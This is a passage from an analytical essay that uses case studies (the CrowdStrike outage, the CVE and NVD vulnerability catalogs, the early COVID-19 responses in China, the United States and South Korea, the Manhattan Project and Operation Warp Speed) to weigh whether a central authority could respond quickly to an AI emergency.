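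Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it. Cybersecurity Dive explained that many of the others were crashing and restarting endlessly, so CrowdStrike could not simply send them a correction. Somebody had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22, and by July 29 about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were online, which is within the normal weekly variation. That figure includes machines that never crashed, so it probably overstates the recovery. The 78 minutes between the update's release and its withdrawal were only about half a percent of the time from release to near-complete recovery.

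The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models similarly took effect in a few hours but took weeks to undo, although in this case the delay was mostly political, not technical. Estimates of how fast a central authority could respond to an AI emergency should therefore include the time needed to reverse a mistake.

CrowdStrike had tested the software behind the update in several ways, but the tests all missed the same flaw. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the tool that checked updates assumed Falcon would receive 21 items. Earlier tests had set Falcon to accept any value for the 21st item, so it never tried to read that item and didn't fail.

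Customers could have caught the error if CrowdStrike had let them delay the update on some of their machines. They could already keep some machines one or two releases behind on Falcon's main program, but that setting didn't cover rapid updates like the faulty file. CrowdStrike has since given customers control over these updates and now releases them in stages. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines and watched for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging also delays protection against new attacks, which is presumably why CrowdStrike had not staged these updates before.

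A supporter of central authority can reply that the same channel could have delivered a good patch just as quickly. If one company had been able to update every copy of OpenSSL in 2014, Heartbleed might have been fixed in an afternoon. This is a strong argument for automatic updates, which many browsers and phones now rely on. But it applies to familiar, tested repairs, and in an emergency there may be no time to test.

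### Two catalogs everyone relies on

Defenders also depend on two catalogs that the US government pays for. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, run by the nonprofit MITRE, gives each publicly known flaw a number so that people can be sure they mean the same one. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products, which help security teams decide what to patch first.

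The NVD fell behind in early 2024 and has not caught up. NIST (2026) reports that its staff analyzed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but that annual submissions had risen by 263% since 2020. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying "our ability to keep up is just not there". AI tools that find flaws are adding to the work.

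In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyze every flaw in its National Vulnerability Database. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to be using and flaws in critical or federal government software. It aims to process the first group within one business day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). NIST moved the rest of its backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the submitter had already supplied one. This fits Bolton and Dewatripont's model, in which the people at the center delegate once they are overloaded. In August, NIST asked the public for ideas on modernizing the database (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*).

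The CVE program, which maintains the world's standard list of software flaws, faced a more sudden crisis. On April 15, 2025, MITRE confirmed that its government funding for the program would run out the next day. Existing records would stay online, but MITRE would add no new ones after April 16, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). The program depended on a contract with one agency, CISA, which extended it for 11 months that night, hours before it would have lapsed, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

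The scare encouraged some people to build alternatives, and CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that rival organizations were already forming. Several lists would be harder to switch off by accident, but if they numbered the same flaw differently, they would bring back the confusion CVE was created to remove. Having several funders for a single list might be a better safeguard.

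The CVE program's funding now looks secure. Brumfield (2026) reports in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract to remove the approaching expiry date, and that the money appears to come from a protected part of CISA's budget.

The CVE program's legal status is less settled. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal to write CISA's role into law through the annual defense bill. The House Rules Committee cleared a CVE amendment for debate on June 29 (runZero, 2026). Officials have warned that rigid rules could stop the program from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

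CISA is also trying to improve the quality of CVE records. It published a plan in September 2026, but experts cited in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) said it left out how to identify software products consistently. By November, CISA had a new framework for the program. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) covers the framework's effects on businesses.

### Who was fast, and what coordination added

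Independent researchers found both Heartbleed and Log4Shell, and a small group of developers fixed each one within 17 days of discovery. The largest websites then protected themselves from Heartbleed within two days. Their operators had skilled staff, knew what software they ran and had a lot to lose, so an order from a central authority would probably have added little.

Distributed response did badly at fixing the last vulnerable systems. Eight weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, between 6% and 13% of the popular sites that had been vulnerable at the start still were. CrowdStrike's customers had almost all their machines running again in under 11 days, even though they had to repair many of them by hand. They probably recovered faster because a crashed computer is obvious to its owner, while a vulnerable one seems to work normally.

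Better coordination before Heartbleed's public announcement would have helped. Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook had advance notice, but the makers of the Ubuntu operating system and the equipment companies Cisco and Juniper did not. Durumeric and colleagues think the hasty disclosure delayed patching. A trusted coordinator could decide who needs to know first, though a longer list makes a leak more likely.

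During Log4Shell, CISA mainly contributed information. Its public list of affected products drew on work by the Dutch national cybersecurity center and an independent researcher, Kevin Beaumont. Companies in its partnership program gave it 17 threat analyses days before publishing them. Defenders were getting more advice than they could handle, much of it from Twitter, and several told the Cyber Safety Review Board that they valued having one trusted source. Others noted that social media sometimes had the information first. Gold Eagle, a newer federal clearinghouse, uses AI to coordinate this kind of work, but *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises for it overblown.

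Israel's national cyber directorate went further by combining its own scans with data from internet providers and an inventory of systems to find vulnerable machines. It told the Board that it had closed the flaw relatively quickly because it had dedicated staff and resources for critical infrastructure. This is the agency's own assessment, but it matches the Heartbleed experiment, in which telling operators which of their machines were vulnerable got more of them to patch.

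Legal power may also have pushed operators to fix a problem they knew about but had put off. In January 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps against Log4Shell. The Board heard anecdotal reports that this prompted considerable patching. The warning came almost four weeks after the fix, which was too late for the first wave of attacks, though still early given that the flaw may last a decade.

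## The first weeks of COVID-19 in China, the United States and South Korea

Three very different governments had to respond to COVID-19 within a few weeks of each other. China is a one-party state, the United States a federal democracy, and South Korea a democracy with a strong national government. In all three, people with the skills to recognize the danger were at work early. The countries differed mainly in how they handled these people's warnings and whom they allowed to help.

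### How Wuhan's warnings went astray

China had prepared for this kind of emergency. Local officials had hidden cases during the SARS epidemic of 2003, so the central government built an online system that could send hospitals' reports to national health authorities immediately. The system cost 730 million yuan, according to a former deputy head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) quoted in South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. In July 2019, national officials rehearsed the arrival of a new coronavirus, according to *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang, 2026). A few months earlier, China CDC's director, Gao Fu, had said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again.

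But the system worked only if hospitals entered their cases. *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021) explains why Wuhan's hospitals did not. After SARS, China centralized disease reporting but put local governments in charge of all but the gravest health emergencies. China CDC, which ran the reporting system, could not make anyone use it. Local leaders decided when to warn the public and gave binding orders to local health officials, who received only non-binding guidance from the health bureaucracy above them. The leaders' careers depended mainly on economic growth and social stability.

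In late December 2019, Wuhan doctors noticed clusters of unusual pneumonia and sent samples to commercial laboratories. By December 27, one laboratory had pieced together most of the genome of a virus resembling SARS and alerted city officials, according to the Associated Press's *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). Hospitals telephoned their cases to the local disease control center instead of entering them in the national system. On December 30, the city health commission told hospitals to email it their cases by 4 p.m. From early January, a hospital could enter a confirmed case only after the city and then the province had approved it. Wuhan reported no new confirmed cases from January 5 to January 17. For most of that time, the city or the province was holding its annual political meetings.

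News of the outbreak reached Beijing anyway. Gao learned of it from social media on December 30, according to Yang, but Nautilus reports that Wuhan's disease control center notified its superiors on December 29. The National Health Commission sent experts to Wuhan on December 31. On either account, the central government knew about the outbreak within four days of the laboratory's alert, but it lacked the honest daily case counts that would have shown how fast the disease was spreading.

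Officials in Wuhan also punished the people most likely to supply that information. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned former classmates in a private chat on December 30, and police made him sign a reprimand four days later. Ai Fen ran a hospital emergency department, and her hospital reprimanded her for sharing a test result. Yang notes that neither doctor fully understood the outbreak. But hospital staff were in the best position to notice colleagues falling ill, which is early evidence that a disease spreads between people. The reprimands gave them a reason to keep quiet about it.

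### The delay at the center

A supporter of central authority would be partly right to blame local officials and argue that they had too much power. A national agency with inspectors in Wuhan's hospitals and the power to issue its own warnings would probably have acted sooner.

However, national bodies also caused delays. A government laboratory in Wuhan had decoded the virus's whole genome by January 2, and two more had done so by January 5, but the National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Its officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and make sure different laboratories' results agreed. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had also decoded the genome, and Zhang published it on January 11 without waiting for the authorities. The government's laboratories published theirs the next day. The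 Associated Press (2024) found that health officials in Beijing had closed the laboratory of one scientist who sequenced the virus as early as January 6.

By later Chinese estimates, the outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between January 2 and January 30, doubling about every four days. At that rate, it grew roughly fivefold in the nine days before Zhang published the virus's sequence. Meanwhile, scientists in Thailand had found a new coronavirus in a traveler from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. Laboratories abroad also needed the sequence to design tests.

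Another rule slowed the announcement of cases. A health official in Guangdong province said in the South China Morning Post's *China’s post-Sars reporting system may explain long delays in announcing new cases* that local hospitals could get a test result quickly, but then had to wait for a second positive result from Beijing, and then for a panel of experts, before anyone could declare the case. Requiring all of them to agree guarded against false alarms but took time.

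Some of the delay came from honest misjudgment. Yang argues that officials and experts had plenty of data but focused too much on infection from animals at a seafood market and too little on spread between people. Outsiders helped correct the mistake. Experts in Hong Kong and Shenzhen recognized the risk early, visitors from Hong Kong and Taiwan asked pointed questions about particular cases in mid-January, and Thailand and Japan reported infected travelers. China confirmed on January 20 that the virus was spreading between people.

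The World Health Organization (WHO), the nearest thing to a world health authority, could do little to speed this up because it cannot force a country to share information. In one internal meeting, its top official in China complained of receiving news only 15 minutes before state television broadcast it. WHO publicly praised China's openness in the hope of getting more data. This praise probably made other governments less worried than they should have been.

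### Three days to close a city

Once the central government acknowledged the danger, it acted with a speed few democracies could have matched. At 10:00 on January 23, it stopped all transport in and out of Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, and closed off the rest of Hubei province a day later, according to Science in the Classroom's *Wuhan lockdown*. Builders finished the 1,000-bed Huoshenshan hospital in about ten days and a larger one, Leishenshan, in under two weeks.

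This is the best evidence in the case for central command, but it concerns only the last part of the response. The lockdown began 27 days after the commercial laboratory identified a SARS-like virus, and only three of those days came after the public confirmation on January 20. A lockdown on January 20 would have shortened that delay by about a ninth.

Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, estimated how much the earlier delay worsened the epidemic. They simulated its spread city by city, using mobile phone data on travel, and estimated that mainland China had about 114,000 cases by February 29. They then repeated the simulation with the country's measures starting earlier or later.

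| Start of measures | Reduction in cases | Cases by February 29 |
|---|---|---|
| January 23 (actual) | – | 114,000 |
| One week earlier | 66% | 39,000 |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% | 16,000 |
| Three weeks earlier | 95% | 6,000 |

Acting three weeks earlier would have meant acting on January 2, by which day a state laboratory had the full genome. Nobody could reasonably have expected the government to close a huge city that day, when it knew of only a few dozen cases. The model also assumes that the whole package of measures would have worked just as well earlier, and its starting estimate is uncertain, with a middle range of 77,000 to 165,000 cases. But a public warning in early January would have been much less disruptive than a lockdown, and it could have started some of the same behavior changes.

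The same model supports the government's rapid action later on. Lai and colleagues estimated that without any measures there would have been 67 times as many cases by the end of February. Finding and isolating infected people did the most good, and keeping people apart did almost as much. The travel bans were the most spectacular use of central power, but they came too late to change the total much, according to the Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's review of the study.

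### One source of tests in the United States

The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first case on January 20, and both authorized their first test on February 4. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a day to approve the test after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) completed its application. But the CDC's test was the only one that American laboratories could legally use for patients until February 29, and most of them could not get it to work.

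The CDC had assigned the development of its COVID-19 test to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a yearly budget of $200,000 to $300,000, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). The laboratory's lead scientist asked for about 20 experienced people and got roughly 13, some part-time. Under pressure to hurry, a second CDC laboratory made the test's ingredients at the same time as copies of the virus's genetic material, which it normally kept separate because the genetic material could contaminate the ingredients. The CDC also shipped kits before it had finished checking their quality.

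On February 10, the CDC told the FDA that ten public health laboratories were having trouble with the kits, and two days later the number was 26. An FDA official who visited the CDC blamed contamination during manufacturing, although the CDC could not determine the cause in its own investigation. Laboratories that had trouble with only one component could leave it out, but the agencies did not tell them this until February 26.

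The FDA did not realize how bad the shortage was. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) reports that the agency dealt with test developers, not with the laboratories using the tests, and assumed that dozens of laboratories were already testing. It learned from the news media that far fewer were, much as Gao had learned about Wuhan. On February 21, the CDC confirmed that only seven public health laboratories were using its test, but insisted that this met the country's needs.

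The CDC's claim was hard to disprove because of the agency's own testing rules. Until February 27, it recommended giving testing priority to people who had traveled to an affected area or had contact with a known patient. Laboratories therefore found few cases among other people, which made the shortage of tests look harmless.

University and hospital laboratories could have filled the gap. In normal times, they often used their own tests without FDA approval. The government's emergency declaration was meant to speed up the response, but it subjected those tests to more scrutiny (The Japan Times, 2020). Many laboratories did not know they could apply for authorization, and those that did struggled to get virus samples to prove that their tests worked. On February 24, the association representing state and local public health laboratories begged the FDA to let some members use their own tests.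 Five days later, the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to start testing first and apply within 15 business days. Seven did so within a week, and 245 by May 11.

The FDA had reason to be cautious. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, argued that "wildly inaccurate test results" would be worse than no tests. In mid-March, the agency let companies sell blood tests for past infection without authorization, and 164 were on the market by the end of April. Some were so poor that the FDA tightened the rules again on May 4. Sah and Stiglitz described this trade-off, in which easier approval lets through more good projects and more bad ones. The FDA had little information when it had to choose between approving bad tests and delaying good ones, but in February it gave too little weight to the harm from delay.

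### The Seattle researchers who tested anyway

The Seattle Flu Study had been collecting nasal swabs from people with coughs and fevers since 2018, so it had the samples and equipment to look for the new virus. In early February 2020, its researchers asked state and federal officials for permission to test the samples. Doerr and Wagner (2020), in *Research ethics in a pandemic*, recount that after about two weeks of refusals, the researchers ran the tests without permission and soon found an infection. The patient had no known link to travel. A state laboratory confirmed the result, and the case came to light on February 28.

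The researchers then sequenced the virus and immediately shared the result with health agencies. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford, Greninger and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the virus had been spreading undetected around Seattle for three to six weeks, doubling about every 3.4 days. Officials quickly introduced social distancing. Federal regulators nonetheless ordered the study to stop testing its stored samples. The University of Washington's ethics board decided in early March that the researchers had a duty to test them, but state regulators stopped the work again on March 9. Two weeks later, the study joined an official public health program.

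Permission in early February would have brought the warning forward by a week at most, because none of the 5,270 samples collected from January 1 to February 20 contained the virus, and the first positive one dates from February 21. Popular versions of this story tend to exaggerate the harm done by the refusals. A warning a week earlier would still have been useful, since the outbreak would have grown about fourfold in that time.

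The officials' objections had merit. Participants had agreed to tests for flu and "other respiratory pathogens", but most of the study's laboratories lacked the certification needed to give patients their results. Doerr and Wagner also worry about researchers who are not accountable to voters deciding for themselves what an emergency permits. A false positive could have frightened the whole city, though the second test at the state laboratory removed much of that risk. A rule that let any competent laboratory look for the virus, but required another to confirm the first finding, would have kept most of the speed and protection.

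### The meeting at Seoul station

On January 27, when South Korea had four known cases, health officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies away from their New Year holidays to a meeting in Seoul's main train station. The officials said they needed a test at once and promised quick approval. One official later told The Japan Times that they had "acted like an army."

South Korean officials shared the work of testing with companies, hospitals and private laboratories. The Korean disease control agency (KCDC) published its testing method so that companies could copy it, and checked their kits against it. A new test that took six hours instead of 24 was available at 18 regional institutes by January 31, according to KCDC (2020). The government approved one company's kit on February 4 and another's on February 12. Forty-seven hospitals and private laboratories had passed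 a proficiency check and begun testing by February 7, and national capacity rose from about 2,000 tests a day to 20,000.

| | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | January 20 | January 20 |
| First authorized test | February 4 | February 4 |
| Second authorized test | February 29 | February 12 |
| Private laboratories allowed to test widely | February 29 | February 7 |
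| Tests done by mid-March | About 60,000 | Over 290,000 |

By mid-March, South Korea had done about 30 times as many tests per person as the United States. The extra capacity was ready when a large outbreak began at a church in Daegu in mid-February. Officials tested almost all of the church's 10,000 local members, about 40% of whom were infected. New cases nationwide fell from a peak of 909 a day to 87 in about two weeks, without a national lockdown. Officials also helped reduce cases by tracing and isolating people who might have caught the virus.

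Strong central direction, such as the January meeting, does not by itself explain South Korea's success, though people often cite that success as proof that such direction works. The country was no less centralized in 2015, when it badly handled an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. It then had no emergency approval for tests, and the national agency did all the testing until the end of May, ten days after the first confirmed case. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. Afterward, the government gave the agency more authority, created a fast approval process and set up regular cooperation with private laboratories. Under these arrangements, bringing in private laboratories took about 60 days for the Zika virus in 2016 and ten days for COVID-19 in 2020.

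South Korea had granted powers in advance, and it used them to add independent testers instead of keeping the work in one office. It also had some luck, since it already had companies able to make test kits, though only one company's kit worked at first. If that kit had failed too, South Korea might have spent February much as the United States did.

### Did democracies act more slowly?

Three countries are too few to show whether political systems affect response speed, so researchers have compared many more. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (2020), Sebhatu and colleagues studied when OECD members, mostly rich democracies, adopted measures such as closing schools. The study's main finding was that governments copied one another. Countries with stronger democratic structures acted later and were more influenced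 by their neighbors. Since nearly all OECD members hold competitive elections, the study mostly compares stronger democracies with weaker ones.

Two wider studies found a similar pattern. Redlin (2022), in *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19*, followed 173 countries from January 2020 to October 2021 and found that democracy and stronger institutions made lockdown measures slower and milder. *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission* measured the time between each country's first detected case and its interventions. The delay averaged 13 days for school closures and 21 for national lockdowns, and less democratic countries acted sooner on average.

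Other researchers disagree. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of this literature, cites Chen and colleagues (2021), who found no significant effect of democracy or media freedom on response speed across 152 countries. It also cites Chiplunkar and Das (2021), who compared 125 countries and found that non-democracies had stricter policies before their first case, but that democracies caught up within about a week of their own first case.

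Counting days from the first case is a poor way to measure speed. By that measure, countries that were badly prepared for epidemics took 10 days to act and well-prepared ones took 22, though preparation presumably doesn't slow a country down. More likely, rich, well-connected countries had cases first, when few governments were closing schools, while the governments of poorer countries had already seen Italy's hospitals fill up by the time the virus reached them. Rich countries also tend to be democracies, so the same bias could make democracies look slow.

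The measure also depends on honest reporting. If response time is counted from the first reported cases, a government that hides its early cases appears to respond faster than it did. Strictness also doesn't measure success. South Korea's mass testing made a national lockdown unnecessary, but a study of lockdowns could count the absence of one as a weak response.

Deaths would be a better test if every country counted them equally well. China reported only 4,791 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020, or 3.2 per million people, according to *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*. *Authoritarian Governments Appear to Manipulate COVID Data* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2020) found that case and death figures from autocracies were suspiciously smooth from day to day. Researchers can reduce their reliance on official COVID-19 figures by comparing deaths from all causes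 with the number expected in a normal year. *Association between democratic governance and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jain, Clarke and Beaney, 2022) did this for 78 countries and found fewer excess deaths in more democratic ones. This is the opposite of the pattern in official death counts, but it is only a correlation, and many autocracies do not publish the necessary data.

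Even a perfect study of democracy would not settle whether central authorities respond faster, because democracy indexes mostly measure elections and civil liberties, not whether one office can give orders to all the others. New Zealand is a very centralized democracy, while authoritarian China left the decision to warn the public of an outbreak to city officials. The United States divides power among 50 states but made its whole testing system depend on one federal laboratory. If democracies did act more slowly, the cause might be elections, courts, respect for privacy or reluctance to confine people, and a central AI authority in a democracy would face all of these too.

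### China's late exit from zero-COVID

After the Wuhan outbreak, China adopted a *zero-COVID* policy, which aimed to end every chain of infection through mass testing, tracking and strict confinement. The policy probably saved a great many lives before vaccines were available. The United States had recorded over a million deaths by May 2022, and even if China's official count was far too low, China had clearly avoided a disaster on that scale.

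The zero-COVID policy became much harder to sustain in early 2022 because the Omicron variant was far more contagious. Shanghai's 25 million residents spent about two months under lockdown that spring. The central government kept the policy until December, after protests had broken out in several cities, and then dropped most of the rules within weeks. It was winter, and many of the oldest people had not had enough vaccine doses. Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the first two months. The estimate is rough because it relies on university obituaries and internet searches. The government initially reported about 60,000 hospital deaths for the first five weeks.

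As in Wuhan, the decision to reverse course came after a long delay and was then carried out very quickly. President Xi Jinping had tied his reputation to the policy, which made it risky for officials to say that it was failing. Local leaders could lose their jobs over an outbreak but rarely over an unnecessary lockdown, so they had a strong incentive to keep the rules. In February 2020, Xi had called for a "centralized, unified, and highly efficient command system". Yang argues that the reforms that followed improved technical capacity but left these political incentives largely unchanged. The main legal changes came only in 2025.

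New Zealand is a useful comparison because its government also had strong central powers and tried to eliminate the virus. It began a national lockdown in March 2020, before its first death. In October 2021, about seven weeks into an outbreak of the more contagious Delta variant, the government announced that it would move away from elimination, 14 months before China did the same. It kept many restrictions while more people got vaccinated. New Zealand is a small, remote country, and living with the virus was easier once most adults had been vaccinated. But its leaders also had to defend the policy every week to reporters and an opposition that wanted to replace them, and they could not suppress bad news.

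## The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed

The American government did not let most laboratories test for COVID-19 until the end of February 2020, but by December it had two vaccines in use through Operation Warp Speed, a crash program it announced in May. The other famous American example of fast central mobilization is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. People who want a national AI project usually have the Manhattan Project in mind. It moved fast only after about three slow years.

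### The report in Briggs's safe

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped him draft. Einstein warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany was probably working on them. The economist Alexander Sachs, who carried the message, did not see Roosevelt until October 11. Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Energy Department's official history, that Sachs won Roosevelt over at breakfast the next day. A new Uranium Committee met on October 21 and soon recommended buying graphite and uranium oxide for experiments. The government made its first payment, $6,000, in February 1940, six months after Einstein's letter.

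The committee's first report named an atomic bomb as a possibility, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account. But the committee could only advise, and it depended on the Army and Navy for money. Szilard later said its pace had delayed the project by a year, according to The History of the Twentieth Century's *The Manhattan Project* (2024). That is only his estimate, and he was impatient, but by early 1941 the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Karl Compton were also complaining that the committee and its chairman, Lyman Briggs, were too slow.

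The decisive calculation came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Britain who were free to think about uranium because the British kept them out of secret radar work. In March 1940 they worked out that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235, when most physicists had assumed tons. *Oliphant, the Father of Atomic Energy* (Binnie, 2006) describes how their colleague Mark Oliphant sent the calculation to a senior government adviser, who had a group of physicists discussing it by April 10. This group became the MAUD Committee, which reported in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible and estimated that one could be ready in about two years.

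The British sent their findings to Briggs and heard nothing. When Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941, he discovered that Briggs had not shown the reports to his committee. The Nuclear Museum quotes Oliphant's recollection that Briggs "had put the reports in his safe." Oliphant then took the message to Lawrence in California, and Lawrence passed it on to more powerful people in Washington.

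The popular version of this story leaves out a second route for the warning. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science and outranked Briggs, had received a draft of the MAUD report from his organization's London office in July, weeks before Oliphant arrived. Gosling writes that Bush went to work immediately, while Binnie writes that Oliphant found him unresponsive and needed Lawrence's help. Either way, the warning got through because people other than Briggs could receive it.

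In 1940 and 1941 the American program lacked a convincing reason to hurry, and giving its leaders more power would not have provided one. Supporters of central authority can fairly point out that the Uranium Committee was a bottleneck with no real power, and that matters improved as Bush gained authority. In June 1940 he needed less than ten minutes to get Roosevelt's approval for a new research body with its own funds. But Briggs remained in charge of uranium under Bush, and two expert reviews that Bush commissioned in 1941 did not establish whether a bomb was possible in time.

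### What changed under Groves

Roosevelt told Bush in October 1941 to move as quickly as possible on research, but not to start production without further permission. The attack on Pearl Harbor that December removed most of the remaining hesitation. In the summer of 1942 the Army took over construction and gave the job to Colonel James Marshall, who delayed buying an excellent factory site in Tennessee to study it further.

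On September 17, 1942, the Army put Colonel Leslie Groves in overall command. Within two days he had acted to obtain the Tennessee site and secured a higher priority rating for scarce materials. He had strong backing in Washington, but the project officially had that under Marshall too. The difference between the two men supports Sah and Stiglitz's finding that a centralized system's performance varies with the people at the top.

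Priority was probably the most valuable thing Groves had. When the project needed more copper for its magnets than the wartime economy could spare, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to make the coils. By the end of the war, the Tennessee complex was using one-seventh of the electricity produced in the country. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts peak direct staff at more than 125,000. The project cost about $2.2 billion, or very roughly $30 to $50 billion today, though the B-29 bomber program cost more.

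Groves left most of the technical choices to others. In October 1942, when scientists in Chicago were undecided between several reactor designs, he gave them a week to choose one and told them that even a wrong decision was better than none. Private companies did much of the work. DuPont built the plutonium plants for its costs plus one dollar, and firms such as Stone & Webster, Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide built or ran the uranium plants.

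Nobody knew the best way to make the material for a bomb, so the project pursued several methods at once. In May 1942, its scientific leaders recommended pursuing all four candidates: three ways of separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and a reactor that would make plutonium. That November, Groves's superiors dropped one, the centrifuge, and moved the rest to full-scale construction without the usual pilot plants.

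This haste caused setbacks. Groves wanted the first electromagnetic separation unit running by July 1, 1943. It broke down so badly during its first trials that he shut it down in December, and the first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant might have revealed the faults earlier, but building one would also have taken time, and the records are not enough to determine which approach would have been faster.

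The project's leaders had twice passed over another method, thermal diffusion. The physicist Philip Abelson kept developing it with money from the Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb project. In April 1944, with two of the main separation plants in trouble, the laboratory director J. Robert Oppenheimer told Groves, who had not been following Abelson's work, that it deserved a closer look. Groves quickly ordered a plant with 2,142 separation columns, about 21 times as many as Abelson's, and gave the contractor 90 days to get it running. It became one of a series of plants that processed the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Groves had the resources to copy the method on that scale, but he could copy it because Abelson had kept developing it outside his command.

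DuPont's independence mattered too. Its engineers gave the first big plutonium reactor many more fuel tubes than the physicists thought necessary, and some scientists complained that this was too cautious. In September 1944 the reactor shut down because a by-product was absorbing its neutrons. The extra tubes let the operators add enough fuel to overcome the problem.

The first atomic explosion took place on July 16, 1945, 34 months after Groves took command. Sachs had met with Roosevelt 35 months before Groves's appointment.

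### Paying for vaccines before they worked

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a summary by the US Government Accountability Office. Much of that time is spent waiting, because a company usually finishes one stage of testing before it pays for the next, and it does not build a large factory for a product that may fail.

Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defense departments, took over much of this financial risk. Through *advance purchases*, the government agreed to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. It also paid some companies to start large-scale manufacturing during clinical trials, knowing it would have to throw the doses away if the trials failed. By the end of 2020, the two departments had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines.

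GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that companies mostly followed normal development practice on a shorter schedule. They overlapped trial phases and ran some animal studies alongside human ones, but all of them collected early safety data from a small group before starting large trials. Most of the time saved therefore came from running steps at the same time, which costs more money when something fails but does not necessarily make the product less safe.

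To reduce the risk of failure, officials supported six vaccines of three types. Two used messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a viral protein. Two delivered similar instructions inside a harmless virus, and two contained the protein itself. According to GAO, only the protein method had already produced a licensed vaccine. If each vaccine had a 40% chance of success and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would work would have been about 95%. But the results were not fully independent, because all six vaccines trained the immune system to recognize the same spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, all six might have failed.

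| Date (2020) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 11 | A Chinese scientist publishes the virus's genome |
| March 16 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| May 15 | The government announces Warp Speed, aiming for 300 million doses, the first of them by January 2021 |
| July 22 | Pfizer agrees to sell the government 100 million doses |
| July 27 | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large final trials |
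| December 11 | The FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine |
| December 14 | Vaccinations begin |
| December 18 | The FDA authorizes Moderna's vaccine |

Operation Warp Speed began more than a third of the way through the 11 months between the publication of the coronavirus's genome and the first vaccine authorization. Moderna and government scientists had designed their vaccine within days of seeing the genome, building on years of research into coronaviruses and messenger RNA. A central program with the same money but without that research could not have produced a vaccine in 2020.

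Pfizer developed its vaccine with the German company BioNTech, which Germany supported with up to €375 million. Pfizer refused American money for research because its chief executive wanted to spare his scientists the bureaucracy. It did accept an advance order worth $1.95 billion from the US government, which would pay only for doses of an authorized vaccine. Pfizer's vaccine was ready a week before Moderna's, although Moderna had received far more help. A guaranteed buyer may therefore be enough for a company as rich as Pfizer, but Moderna had never brought a product to market and probably could not have paid for large trials and factories by itself.

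The government also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. By December 2020 it had given priority to 18 vaccine supply contracts. Shortages still persisted, and one manufacturing plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually been ready to ship within a week.

### The last mile

Officials had said they would vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020. By December 30 they had distributed about 12 million doses, and fewer than 3 million people had received one. Reporting delays and the holidays explained some of the gap. But the federal plan largely ended with delivery to the states, which had to find staff, book appointments and decide who came first. Most of the federal money for this work came from a law that President Trump signed on December 27, almost two weeks after the first injections.

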